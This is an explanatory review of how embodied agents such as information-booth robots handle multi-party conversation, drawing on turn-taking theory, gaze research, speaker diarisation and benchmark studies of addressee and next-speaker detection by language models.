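# How embodied AI agents should manage attention among several people at once

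## How people share a conversation among three or more

An embodied agent is a robot, or an avatar on a screen or in virtual reality, that shares a space with people and can visibly look at them. Examples include robots that greet hotel guests or guide museum visitors, and animated characters on kiosks. These agents often meet people in groups and take part in multi-party conversations, which have at least three participants, including the agent. The agent then has to divide its attention among the others. It must work out who is talking to whom, decide whether to speak, show whom it is addressing, and let people who are waiting know that it has noticed them. Engineers have mostly built dialogue systems for one user at a time, where few of these problems arise. People deal with them whenever three or more talk together, and researchers in sociology, linguistics and psychology have studied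 how they do it for half a century.

*Footing In Human-Robot Conversations* (Mutlu, Shiwa and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the difficulty of sharing a conversation with a scene in an Osaka shopping mall, where a humanlike robot, Robovie, staffs an information booth. A shopper called Aiko asks where the nearest Muji store is and whether it sells furniture. While they are talking, another shopper, Yukio, walks up wanting this month's programme for the amphitheatre. The robot glances briefly at Yukio and turns back to Aiko. Later a couple, Katsu and Mari, ask about Korean restaurants, and the robot asks about their tastes before recommending one.

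When Aiko is alone at the booth, anything she says is for the robot, anything the robot says is for her, and when one of them stops it is the other's turn. Once Yukio arrives, the robot has to keep Aiko as its partner while showing Yukio that it has seen him. With the couple, both people are in the conversation, so either could answer when the robot asks how far they are willing to walk. If Katsu then looks at Mari and says "ten minutes?", he is asking her, and a robot that takes the remark as its cue will talk over her reply.

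### Who speaks next

The standard account of how people take turns in conversation comes from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), one of the founding papers of conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. In this account, speakers build their turns from units, each of which can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or sometimes one word. While a unit is under way, listeners can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. The turn may change hands at the point where the unit could first count as finished, called a transition-relevance place. In one of the paper's transcripts, from a service desk, the clerk asks "What is your last name" and adds the caller's first name, Loraine, but the caller is already answering "Dinnis" over it. The question was complete enough at "name", and the caller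 started there without waiting for silence.

At each transition-relevance place three rules apply, in this order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.

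If the speaker continues, the same three rules apply at each subsequent transition-relevance place until the turn passes. Turn allocation is how people settle who speaks next, whether the current speaker chooses someone or somebody starts without being chosen. The floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment.

Ranking the two ways of allocating a turn prevents conflicting claims. If both were open at once, the robot could select Mari while Katsu selected himself, and each would have a good claim to the same turn. The ranking also determines what a silence means. After a question to Mari, as Sacks and colleagues point out, a silence is a pause that belongs to her, since she has the turn and has not yet begun. After a remark in which the speaker selected nobody, anyone may end a silence of the same length, and if nobody does, the conversation lapses.

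With two people, "you speak, then I speak" satisfies these rules, since the other person is the only one the speaker can select and the only one who can start speaking unselected. The third rule only makes a turn longer. A listener who lets a transition-relevance place pass loses nothing, because they will get the next turn eventually.

With a third participant, a listener is no longer guaranteed the next turn. If Mari wants to say something but holds back, Katsu may ask the robot a question instead, and Mari loses her chance to make the remark. Anyone who wants to speak is therefore under pressure to start at the first opportunity. A speaker who cares who comes next has to choose that person before the first point where the current turn could end, or somebody else may jump in. Sacks and colleagues expect turns to get shorter for both reasons. An agent that keeps the two-person rule will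 answer questions that Katsu meant for Mari, and it may never get to speak if it waits for its turn.

Turns also don't rotate evenly. The person who spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak again next, largely because a question such as "Where?" or "Who?" returns the turn to whoever said the unclear thing. This tendency can't be seen in a pair, but among three people it can leave one out, and among four it can leave out two, who can then start their own conversation. In one of the paper's transcripts, a group of five splits this way, with two people discussing a hearing aid while the others debate whether a salami has dried out.

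The turn-taking rules describe conversation, so they do not cover everything that happens at an information booth. Debates, ceremonies and interviews allocate turns differently, often by fixing the order in advance. Customer service uses another system, and Yukio is waiting for service, so he has no claim to the turn at the next transition-relevance place in Aiko's conversation, however long the silence. How the robot should treat him while he waits is a separate problem.

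### Members of the conversation and people nearby

The turn rules take it as given who is in the conversation. The sociologist Erving Goffman addressed that question in his essay "Footing" (1979), his word for the position a person takes toward the talk. According to Goodwin and Goodwin's *Participation* (2004), Goffman first criticised the view of talk as an exchange between one speaker and one hearer, then divided the hearer into several kinds of participant. He mainly distinguished ratified participants, whom the others recognise as members of the conversation, from everybody else who can hear it. Among the ratified participants, he separated those the speaker is addressing from those the speaker is not.

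Clark and Carlson (1982) argued in *Hearers and speech acts* that a speaker does something to all the members of a conversation at once, including those not being addressed. When the robot asks Katsu whether he eats pork, it also informs Mari that it has asked him. The robot can then turn to Mari and ask "And you?" because it can count on her having followed the exchange.

In the booth scene, Aiko is the addressee while the robot gives directions, because the robot is speaking to Aiko. When the robot asks Katsu its question, he is the addressee and Mari is a side participant, a member of the conversation whom the robot is not currently addressing. Katsu and Mari can swap roles with the next sentence. After the glance, Yukio is a bystander, because he is outside the conversation but his presence has been acknowledged. A shopper tying a shoelace two metres away, who hears every word but whom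 the robot gives no sign of noticing, is an overhearer.

These distinctions affect what people say. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), speakers helped one partner, and then a second, to arrange a set of unusual figures. With the first partner, long descriptions shrank to short references as the two built up shared knowledge. Speakers kept using the short references if the second partner had sat in on the first conversation as a silent side participant. Their references became less efficient if the second partner had not been a participant, even when that person had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures. A robot with a record of everything said near its booth therefore cannot tell from the record alone what it can assume each person shares.

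Authors use "bystander" and "overhearer" in conflicting ways. Goffman calls anyone unratified within range a bystander, and treats overhearers and eavesdroppers as kinds of bystander. Clark's *Using Language* (1996), which opens with *Language Use*, makes "overhearer" the broader term and defines a bystander as an overhearer who is openly present. *On the part of ratified participants* (2014) counts a supposed bystander as ratified if the speaker means that person to understand. By that definition, if the robot tells Aiko "this will take one more minute" and means Yukio to understand it too, Yukio would be a member of the conversation.

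Mutlu and colleagues call a non-participant a bystander if the speaker acknowledges that person's presence, and an overhearer if the speaker does not. These definitions are the ones to use for embodied agents, because Yukio cannot inspect the robot's intentions and can judge only by its behaviour.

### Choosing someone to answer

The first turn rule applies only when the current speaker has selected someone to speak next. According to Sacks and colleagues, this requires both an utterance that calls for a particular kind of response, such as a question, greeting, invitation or complaint, and some way of showing who should respond. A question put to the whole group selects nobody, so anyone may answer. Addressing someone without calling for a response doesn't select them either. When Katsu answers the robot, he is plainly talking to it, but the robot has no special claim on the next turn, and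 Mari may well comment next.

Saying a person's name is the clearest way to single them out. Everyone within earshot hears it, including people who are looking elsewhere. However, a robot at a booth seldom knows people's names.

The word "you" shows that the speaker means someone present, but not which person or, in English, how many people. If someone asks a couple "Do you like spicy food?", the question could be for either person or for both, and listeners can usually tell which from where the speaker is looking.

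A speaker can select who should reply through what they say, without pointing. If the robot asks how the noodle place was last week, and only Katsu visited the booth last week, Katsu should answer. Sacks and colleagues describe two couples talking together. When one person suggests going to the movies, everyone hears the invitation as meant for the other couple, and the speaker's own spouse does not reply. This works only when the people present know the relevant facts about one another. If Mari doesn't know that Katsu came by last week, she may think the robot has confused them with other customers.

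Gaze has drawn the most research, with mixed findings. In the 1960s the psychologist Adam Kendon observed pairs in conversation and reported that speakers looked at the listener at the end of about 71% of turns, which he took as a way of handing over the turn. Degutyte and Astell (2021), in *The Role of Eye Gaze in Regulating Turn Taking in Conversations*, reviewed 29 studies of human conversation and counted eleven later ones that agree with Kendon about the ends of turns. A later study of a five-person group found a similar figure, 69%.

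Four studies in the review reject the idea that gaze regulates turn-taking. In one of them, Rossano and colleagues compared speakers of Italian, Tzeltal (a language of Mexico) and Yélî Dnye (spoken in Papua New Guinea). People asking questions mostly looked at the listener throughout, and in each language they turned their eyes back at the end of the question in fewer than 8% of cases. A steady look cannot mark when the turn passes, but in a group it can still show who should take it.

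*Gaze, addressee selection and turn-taking in three-party interaction* (Auer, 2018) distinguishes between using gaze to choose addressees and using it to choose the next speaker. A speaker who is addressing two people can rarely look at both at once, so they alternate between them. The person they look at last is more likely to speak next, but does not always do so. Degutyte and Astell note that in Auer's recordings of German conversations, when a speaker asked both listeners a question, the one the speaker had looked at was sometimes slow to answer, and the other answered first. People can also decline a turn by looking away from the speaker, or pass it on by looking at the third person.

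Unlike a name, a speaker's look selects someone to talk next only if that person and the others see it, as Gene Lerner pointed out in *Selecting next speaker* (2003). A listener who misses the look may take a turn meant for somebody else. Suppose the robot looks at Mari and asks "Would you rather sit outside?" while Katsu is reading the mall map. Katsu hears the question but does not see the look, so he reasonably takes "you" to mean him and answers. Blythe and colleagues, whose study of conversations in four Australian Aboriginal languages is covered in the same review, found that selection often failed where seating got in the way or where speaker and addressee were not looking at each other. Speakers who got no response then did more to engage the person, for instance by turning their head toward them or using their name.

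### When listeners look to the next speaker

Lerner's condition would be hard to meet if side participants paid little attention to the speaker. Holler and Kendrick (2015), in *Unaddressed participants' gaze in multi-person interaction*, measured where and when side participants look. Groups of three English speakers, nearly all of whom knew one another, sat in an evenly spaced triangle and chatted for twenty minutes while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Seven groups gave usable recordings. The researchers selected questions that one person asked a second and that the second answered, which made the third a side participant. In 105 of these exchanges, a little under half of those with adequate eye data, the third person's gaze went directly from the questioner to the answerer.

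The gaze most often left the questioner about 50 milliseconds before the question ended, and 60% of the shifts came before the end. Holler and Kendrick allowed 200 milliseconds for preparing an eye movement, based on laboratory work. That puts the typical decision to look away about 250 milliseconds before the end of the question.

The side participants seem to have moved their eyes when they recognised a transition-relevance place, a point where the question could be complete, rather than forecasting the question's end from far off. More than half of the 105 questions could have ended sooner than they did, which makes the gaze shifts look like predictions of the end. For example, "were you on a bike — at that time?" is complete at "bike". Measured from that first possible completion, the typical shift came about 160 milliseconds afterwards, and its preparation started about 40 milliseconds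 before.

The gaze shifts might also have been a reaction to the sound of the answer. To check, the researchers looked at the 54 exchanges in which the answer began more than 200 milliseconds after the first possible completion. The shifts in these exchanges clustered at about 105 milliseconds, no later than the rest, although they should have come later if the answer had triggered them. In the 15 exchanges where the answer came early, the shifts also came earlier, so an early answer attracts people's gaze as well.

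Holler and Kendrick explain the timing by its benefits to the listener. Someone who keeps looking at the questioner until the question could be over sees nearly all of the questioner's face and gestures, catches most of the answerer's reaction, and looks attentive to each in turn. Side participants who do this are also watching the speaker's face at about the time when a look would select the next speaker, as Lerner's condition requires, though the study did not test this. The figures cover only questions, a third of which came from one talkative group. In the remaining exchanges, the third person kept looking at one place or looked from the answerer to the questioner, so a robot cannot assume that everybody saw where it was looking.

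### Where people stand and sit

What people can see depends on how they position themselves. In *Conducting Interaction* (1990), Kendon observed that people who stand and talk together turn toward a shared space between them, which each can reach directly and which they keep for themselves. He called this arrangement an F-formation. Two people may stand face to face, at a right angle or side by side, and larger groups tend toward a circle. When someone joins, the members shift to make room, and a person who has not joined stays outside the formation.

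At the booth, Aiko and the robot face each other across such a space, and Yukio stands outside it. An observer can infer a good deal about Yukio's role from his position before he speaks. Katsu and Mari stand next to each other at the counter, where each can see the robot clearly but the other only poorly.

Where people sit affects where they look. In two small Japanese studies that Degutyte and Astell describe, Jokinen and colleagues recorded three-person conversations. A person who sat facing both partners divided their gaze equally between them. A person with one partner in front and the other alongside looked at the one in front about 40% of the time, at the one alongside about 15%, and into the distance for the remaining 45%. If Mari hardly looks at Katsu while he talks, the most likely reason may be where she is standing, and a robot that counts her glances to measure her interest in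 him would then underestimate it.

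## Working out who spoke, to whom, and who is expected to answer

Someone standing at the booth can usually tell at a glance who is talking to whom, but a robot has to work it out from microphones and cameras. When Katsu turns to Mari and says "ten minutes?", the robot must detect speech, identify the voice as Katsu's, estimate which way he is facing, and combine this with his words to conclude that he is asking Mari. The last step is called addressee detection, which means inferring whom an utterance is meant for, and in particular whether it is meant for the agent. Each step relies on the ones before it. If the robot attributes the voice to Mari, it will not consider her as a possible addressee, so it cannot reach the right answer.

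### From a sound to a speaker

A speech detector has to decide where one utterance ends and the next begins. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants and timed their speech with a detector that joined stretches of speech less than 800 milliseconds apart. If a robot used that setting on a microphone that Katsu and Mari share, it would treat his question and her quick reply as one utterance, and in later steps it would look for one speaker instead of two.

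Diarisation divides recorded sound into stretches and assigns each to a speaker. One clue is the direction of the sound, because a voice from the left reaches the left-hand microphones first. *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software estimates the direction of a voice from how the sound reaches each microphone. The robot then combines this estimate with its tracking of the people around it to locate the speaker. Lip movements and the character of the voice are also clues.

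*BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to know where a sound came from. It used 9,498 utterances from the AMI corpus of recorded meetings and from conversations recorded through augmented-reality glasses. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, had to name the speaker and the addressee. From camera frames, it named the right speaker 54% of the time, rising to 74% when the researchers marked on the frames where the sound came from. A mark taken from a different utterance cut accuracy on the meetings to about 35%, which confirms that the model was using the direction. On the meetings, though, the model did no better than a simple rule that names whoever sits nearest to the measured direction.

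A robot needs both sound direction and lip movement to work out who is speaking. Direction is unreliable when people stand close together. In another set of recordings, when two people less than 15 degrees apart talked at once, direction alone matched 59% of the speech to the right face, while lip movement matched 95%. But lip movement can't identify a speaker who is off camera. In the glasses recordings, 68% of the video frames with overlapping speech had a speaker off camera, and the microphones detected this in 78% of those frames.

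To reply promptly, a robot also has to decide quickly who spoke, which makes errors more likely. When a live diarisation program could use five seconds of later sound, its error rate on the meetings was 26.5%, counting speech that it missed, detected where there was none, or attributed to the wrong person. With only half a second, the rate was 4.5 percentage points higher.

The first minutes are even worse if the system has to learn how its microphones and camera line up. In eight meetings, a system using vision alone matched 60% of the speech to the right face. When the system also had to learn the directions, it matched only 40% after one minute, because just two or three people had spoken and it had linked most seats to the wrong faces. It did better than vision alone by the fifth minute and reached 72% after ten, but many visits to an information booth would be over by then. A robot whose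 microphones and camera are fixed in place can calibrate them once, but it still has to learn which voice belongs to which face whenever someone new walks up. Lobandi and colleagues did not measure how long that takes.

### From the speaker to the addressee

Identifying speakers more accurately did little to help the model identify addressees. The mark that raised speaker accuracy by 20 points raised addressee accuracy by about two, and the model identified addressees as well from the transcript alone as from the camera. Lobandi and colleagues used hand-made annotations of the meetings to trace the problem. When a speaker was talking to one person, a rule based on turn order and attention picked the right person 79% of the time. It was much harder to tell whether the speaker was addressing one person or the whole group. Wording, turn structure and even hand-annotated gaze reached only 56–63%,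 compared with 50% for guessing. Overall, addressee accuracy stayed near 50–60% with every method they tried.

Speakers looked at their addressee in 45% of the utterances meant for one person. A robot that always treated whoever the speaker looked at as the addressee would therefore misidentify or miss the addressee in more than half of these cases, even if it tracked gaze perfectly.

People may also look at the agent while talking to each other. In *Multimodal Addressee Detection in Multiparty Dialogue Systems*, Tsai, Stolcke and Slaney used recordings of two or three people playing a quiz with an animated face on a monitor. The players kept looking at the screen as they discussed their answers, so leaving out all the visual information barely changed the error rate in detecting who was being addressed. The sound of the speech was the best guide. People tend to speak louder to a computer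 and then pause for its reply.

Speech models may fail to use an assistant's name as a cue that it is expected to answer, even when the name would be obvious in a transcript. Ma and colleagues generated 2,000 group conversations, each in two versions. In one version, somebody asks the assistant, Aria, for help by name. In the other, only the context shows that the request is for Aria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that received a transcript with the speakers labelled, responded 64.3 percentage points more often when the request included the name. The two versions also differ in some other wording, so the name may not explain all of that difference. Eight speech models that received the conversations as continuous sound showed no significant difference between the versions.

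### What 81% accuracy can hide

Accuracy, the usual score for addressee detection, can make a useless system look good. For *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), Inoue, Lala and colleagues recorded groups of three people in Kyoto discussing questions such as which city should replace Tokyo as Japan's capital. They labelled 387 turns by whether the speaker had explicitly addressed someone as the next speaker, which happened in 75 turns, about 20%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received a transcript of each turn with five turns of context and labelled 80.9% of the turns correctly. Always answering "nobody in particular" would have been correct for 80.6%.

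In 100 such turns, the speaker chooses who should speak next in about 19 and leaves the next turn open in the other 81. A program that always answers "nobody" gets 81 right without detecting anything, and GPT-4o gets the same score. It recognises 79 of the 81 open turns and wrongly names somebody in the other two. In the 19 turns where the speaker chooses somebody, it names the right person in two, names the wrong person in two, and answers "nobody" in 15. A robot that relied on GPT-4o would treat most questions meant for Mari as open to anyone and start answering them.

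Accuracy can even rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a detector finds the right person in 15 of the 19 turns addressed to someone in particular, and wrongly names somebody in 16 of the 81 open turns. Its accuracy is 80%, one point lower than that of the program that detects nothing, although it would prevent most of the interruptions. Benchmarks therefore need to report results for the two kinds of turn separately.

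GPT-4o did well when the question was explicit, as when one participant asked another by name for an opinion. It missed remarks such as "Not Tennoji, but Namba, I think", where the speaker was looking at the person who had just suggested Tennoji. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when Inoue and colleagues added gaze to the prompt, although gaze should have helped with such remarks. The model named somebody in 48 turns instead of 23, and was right in only 12 of the 48. The researchers had estimated gaze automatically from video and reduced it to one label for the last second of each turn, so it is unclear from this test whether the model used gaze badly or the estimates were poor.

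### Models compared with people

A low score means less if people would also find the task hard. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, compared models with people on AMI meetings of four participants. Twelve people watched recordings that paused after every utterance. At each pause they said whom the speaker was addressing and who was likely to speak next, and they could name several possible next speakers. The researchers inferred from the second answer whether the person expected a change of speaker. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the same tasks, then repeated the test with some information removed or added.

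The table gives results for 347 utterances. The next-speaker score, F1, combines how often the named candidates were right with how often they included the actual next speaker. It covers only utterances after which the speaker changed.

| | Addressee (accuracy, %) | Change of speaker (accuracy, %) | Next speaker (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random answer | 28.4 | 64.6 | 25.0 |
| People | 66.6 | 75.0 | 60.1 |
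| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini without sound and video | 59.6 | 69.5 | 64.8 |
| Gemini without earlier conversation | 38.3 | 67.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemini with hand-labelled gaze | 64.1 | 71.3 | 62.6 |

People were significantly better than Gemini at identifying addressees and changes of speaker, but they were still wrong about the addressee a third of the time. Gemini relied mostly on the earlier conversation. Its next-speaker score fell almost to chance without that context, whereas removing all sound and video changed little and even raised that score. When the researchers gave Gemini gaze labels made by hand, its scores for addressee and next speaker improved. The video already showed where people were looking, so Gemini was evidently not extracting all of that information from it.

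Text models did best at predicting the next speaker, and Fukuda and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen3-14B, outscored people. The models had an advantage because they were given the transcript of the earlier conversation, while people had to remember it. The human participants were also not native speakers of English, and they were watching other people's meetings from a fixed camera. Both the people and the models were told who was speaking and what they had said. A robot would have to work this out for itself, and diarisation introduces errors.

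These results are better than GPT-4o's in Kyoto, even allowing for the difference in task. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the newer models, the language, the type of conversation and the longer context may all have contributed. In their tests with Qwen3-14B, addressee detection kept improving until the model had about 40 earlier utterances, eight times as many as GPT-4o received.

### Predicting the next speaker when the turn is open

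A test should reward a model for declining to name a next speaker when the current speaker has selected nobody. In *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 turns from the Kyoto recordings with this in mind. They marked a next speaker only if the current speaker had addressed one person with something that calls for a response, such as a question. This was true of 127 turns, and the other 873 were open.

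They tested three sizes of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, with and without a summary of the turn-taking rules of Sacks and colleagues, and with and without a picture taken at the end of the turn. Without the rules, the models named a next speaker almost every time. They named one in 99% of the turns where the speaker had selected someone, but recognised only 2% of the open turns as open. An agent that always assumes someone else has been selected would hardly ever speak. GPT-4o had made the opposite mistake, so newer models are not necessarily better at recognising open turns.

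With the rules in the prompt, the models recognised 64% of the open turns on average, but the share of turns in which they named somebody when the speaker had made a choice fell to 76%. Some of the improvement was inevitable because one researcher had labelled the turns by the same rules. The result shows that the models can apply the rules when told to but do not do so by default.

Mori and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from the pictures. But when the models had the rules, adding a picture made all three model sizes name somebody more often. For the largest model, the share of selected turns in which it named someone rose from 76% to 94%, and the share of open turns it recognised fell from 86% to 65%.

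Two turns show how a picture can help or mislead the model. In one, a speaker asks "So, what do you think?" while looking and pointing at A. From the text alone, the model judged that anyone could answer, but with the picture it correctly chose A. In the other, C says that someone living alone on a desert island would have nobody to watch the fire, and A agrees while looking at C. The look showed whom A was addressing, but the model took it as a sign that C should respond. A had only agreed with C, which does not oblige anyone to answer, and B spoke next.

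### When the speaker faces someone else

To test whether a model weighs facing direction against other evidence or simply follows it, researchers need cases where facing direction points to the wrong person. They can create such cases at will in virtual reality. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) introduces LOOKAWAY, a set of 40 artificial conversations, each with two characters and an agent in a shared virtual room. The paper also uses LOOKAWAY to test what the agent reveals about one person to another.

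Each conversation has 30 turns. A character plainly speaks to the agent in six of them and to the other character in sixteen. The remaining eight are ambiguous because their wording could suit either listener, as in "What time does that place close?" A computer program first assigned an addressee to every turn, and a language model then wrote the words. Half of the 320 ambiguous turns in the whole set were for the agent, so an agent that always or never answered them would be right half the time. The speaker faced the assigned addressee in 200 of the ambiguous turns and the other listener in 120.

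The researchers tested whether three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could decide when to respond and when to stay silent. They tested the models with and without a line of text saying where people were facing, such as "Tom 4.6m, looking at you". One model, nemotron3, answered 61.9% of the turns that were plainly for the other character, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis. The other two judged at least 98% of the turns with an obvious addressee correctly. The table shows their accuracy on the ambiguous turns when they had the current speaker's profile.

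| | Without facing direction | With facing direction |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3.6, speaker faces the addressee | 56.0% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.6, speaker faces the other listener | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| mistral-small3.2, speaker faces the addressee | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| mistral-small3.2, speaker faces the other listener | 62.5% | 11.7% |

On the 120 misleading turns, the extra line changed 55 of qwen3.6's right answers to wrong ones and corrected none. In one of these turns, Tom asks, "What are the most critical success factors for this project?" He is asking the agent but facing Robin, and the agent stays silent. Giving the models both characters' profiles made little difference. Across both set-ups, the two models followed the facing direction in 85–94% of the misleading turns.

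Warnings helped only a little. When the prompt included a warning that the speaker's facing direction is sometimes wrong, qwen3.6 followed the direction in 85.0% of the misleading turns, down from 90.8%. A stronger warning, to rely on the conversation if the two conflicted, lowered this to 81.7%, but it also reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 91.5% on the turns where the speaker did face the addressee.

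The fall to 9.2% is less serious than it looks, because the ambiguous turns gave the models almost no evidence to weigh against the facing direction. Four human annotators who saw only the text of 35 such turns were right 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. If the words could be for anyone and the speaker is looking at Robin, Robin is the best guess. Telling the models to rely on the conversation could not help much, because the conversation did not contain the answer. People may still rely on the facing direction less than the models do, since the annotators reached only 71.6% on 25 other ambiguous turns where they were given the correct direction.

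Al-Ratrout and colleagues used misleading facing directions only in the ambiguous turns, so they did not test whether a spoken name outweighs the direction the speaker is facing. A harder test would have the speaker say "Robin, what time does it close?" while looking at the agent. The dialogue was also synthetic, there were only two human characters, and the models were small enough to run on one graphics card, with their reasoning mode turned off. Larger models may behave differently. The experiment does show that when the words don't make clear who is being addressed, errors in the facing direction carry over almost directly into these models' decisions about whether to speak. In virtual reality the system has the exact direction of each avatar's head, but a robot has to estimate this from video and will sometimes get it wrong.

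Training on misleading cases is one possible remedy. For *Whom to Respond To?*, Zhu, Miyoshi and Okafuji (2025) recorded 60 short videos of pairs of people talking to a small humanoid robot that a person controlled remotely. They designed some scenes so that people looked at one listener while speaking to another, or spoke without looking at their listener. They then trained a system on these 82 minutes of video to decide whether the robot should respond, and to whom.

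The system extracts features from the video and the transcribed speech and passes them to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. One part predicts who is speaking to whom. Another uses that prediction and the same features to decide on a response. The researchers trained both parts together by minimising the sum of their errors plus two small penalties. One penalty discourages predicting that the same person keeps talking turn after turn. The other encourages the robot to respond to people who address it and discourages it from taking many turns in a row.

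When the speaker's gaze did not match the addressee, the system chose correctly 60.0% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a rule based on gaze and 22.4% for GPT-4o. When gaze did match, the gaps were smaller: the system scored 72.2%, the gaze rule 65.5% and GPT-4o 67.0%. The system took about a hundredth of a second per decision once the video and speech had been processed, while GPT-4o took 5.9 seconds.

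The penalties and the joint training probably had little to do with the gain on mismatched gaze, because a version with neither scored 60.3% on those cases. The gain more likely came from training the system on scenes of the same kind, which GPT-4o had not been trained on. Zhu and colleagues credit the penalties and joint training with a small rise in average accuracy, from 64.5% to 66.2%, but the published averages are unreliable, because one version's average is higher than both of the figures that make it up. The recordings do not show whether the system would work with strangers in a real shopping mall.

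### Address by degrees

All these tests assume that every utterance has one correct label, whether a person, the group or nobody. Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) question this in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*. Three annotators labelled 3,078 turns from the Kyoto recordings, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They often disagreed over whether a turn was addressed to a particular person or to everyone, the same distinction that every method Lobandi and colleagues tried on the meetings failed to make.

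In one exchange, C looks at B and asks what they were supposed to do in Tokyo. B turns to A and asks whether there was something they were supposed to do. A looks at C and answers, "Shopping." Two annotators decided that A was addressing C, and the third decided that A was addressing everyone. Mori and colleagues argue that both views are partly right, because A is mainly answering C but also deals with B's question, and so addresses B to a lesser degree.

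They therefore give each listener an address level between 0 and 1. The two levels do not have to add up to 1, since a speaker can fully address both people. For listeners 1 and 2, the levels (1, 0) mean that the speaker is addressing only listener 1, (0, 1) only listener 2, (1, 1) both, and (0, 0) neither. These four points correspond to the labels an annotator can choose. The closer a turn lies to one of the points, the more likely an annotator is to choose its label:

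Pr(label *c*) ∝ exp(α − λ*d*²)

Here *d* is the distance from the turn's levels to the point for label *c*, α reflects how readily a given annotator uses that label, and λ sets how quickly the label becomes less likely with distance. The researchers estimated the levels from the three labels on each turn.

Suppose A's answer has a level of 0.9 for C and 0.4 for B. The squared distance is 0.17 to the point for "C only" and 0.37 to the point for "everyone", and the other two points are much further away. If λ is 5 for every label and the annotators have no preferences, each annotator has about a 72% chance of choosing C and a 26% chance of choosing everyone. Three annotators could therefore easily cast two votes for C and one for everyone without any of them making a mistake.

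The levels predicted who spoke next better than a yes-or-no label based on the majority vote. They also better predicted how long listeners looked at the speaker and, by a narrower margin, how often listeners made brief responses such as "yeah". This suggests that the levels describe something real. According to the fitted model, a typical listener with a level of 0 has about a 32% chance of speaking next, and one with a level of 1 has about a 58% chance, so even a fully addressed listener often does not speak next.

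These results don't prove that address comes in degrees. A middle value could also mean the speaker was addressing one person and the annotators could not tell whom. Listeners in the room may have been unsure too, which would explain their in-between behaviour. Three labels per turn, from conversations in one language, are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Either explanation is a problem for benchmarks with one label per utterance. If the official label for "Shopping" is C, a model that answers "everyone" gets no credit, although one of three careful annotators gave that answer. Disagreements like this may account for some of the errors that keep scores near 60% on meetings, since annotators of the AMI corpus also agreed only moderately about addressees. Mori and colleagues had to leave out another 134 turns because all three annotators disagreed, so there was no majority label.

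The figures also depend heavily on what counts as addressing someone. In the Kyoto recordings, 55% of the annotators' labels named a particular person. The share was about 20% in the 2025 benchmark, where the test was whether the speaker had explicitly addressed someone as the next speaker, and 13% under the next-speaker study's stricter rule. The studies used different selections of turns, but much of the gap must come from the definitions, because people often talk to someone without requiring an answer. If a benchmark kept every annotator's label and separately recorded whether the utterance called for a reply, researchers could tell whether a model had misidentified the addressee or had only wrongly predicted that this person would speak.

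## Deciding when the agent may speak

Even after the robot has worked out that Katsu's "ten minutes?" was probably for Mari, it has to decide how long to stay silent and what to do if Mari doesn't answer. Most dialogue systems never face this decision because they reply to every input. *Computational Models for Multiparty Turn-Taking* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2010) calls this the "you speak then I speak" assumption and proposes a model to replace it. Bohus and Horvitz tried the model at Microsoft Research on an animated quizmaster that played with two or three people at a time.

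### Four actions and one floor

In the model, exactly one participant has the floor at any moment, and every participant is always performing one of four actions. The participant who has the floor either holds it or releases it, and each of the others either tries to take it or does nothing (the null action). The floor passes from one participant to another only when the first releases it while the second is trying to take it. If Mari starts talking while the robot is holding the floor, she is performing a take, but the robot keeps the floor until it performs a release.

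A speaker can release the floor to one person, to several or to nobody in particular, so the model covers both ways Sacks and colleagues found that people allocate turns.

The system repeats these steps continuously:

1. It detects speech and estimates who is speaking and to whom.
2. It assigns each person an action. Someone who has the floor is holding it while they speak, and once they stop they are releasing it to whomever they last addressed. Someone without the floor is taking it if they speak and performing null if they are silent.
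3. It moves the floor if a release has met a take.
4. It decides whether to prepare something to say, and chooses its own floor action.

Applied to an exchange at the information booth, the steps work like this:

| What happens | Katsu | Mari | Robot | Floor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot asks Katsu how far he will walk | null | null | hold | Robot |
| The robot finishes its question | null | null | release to Katsu | Robot |
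| Katsu asks Mari, "ten minutes?" | take | null | release to Katsu | Katsu |
| Katsu stops | release to Mari | null | null | Katsu |
| Mari says, "I could do fifteen" | release to Mari | take | null | Mari |
| Mari stops | null | release to Katsu | null | Mari |
| Katsu tells the robot, "Up to fifteen" | take | release to Katsu | null | Katsu |
| Katsu stops and the robot answers | release to robot | null | take | Robot |

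The robot stays silent while the couple confer because neither of them releases the floor to it. The system still interprets every utterance as soon as it detects it, and decides separately whether to speak. By the time Katsu turns back, the robot has already registered both walking times and could have started looking for restaurants. Similarly, when one player suggested an answer to another, the quizmaster system highlighted the answer on the screen and let them go on talking.

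The system prepares a contribution when somebody releases the floor to it, or when somebody releases the floor to another person and nobody takes it for a set time. Each planned contribution also has its own settings, such as whether people may interrupt it.

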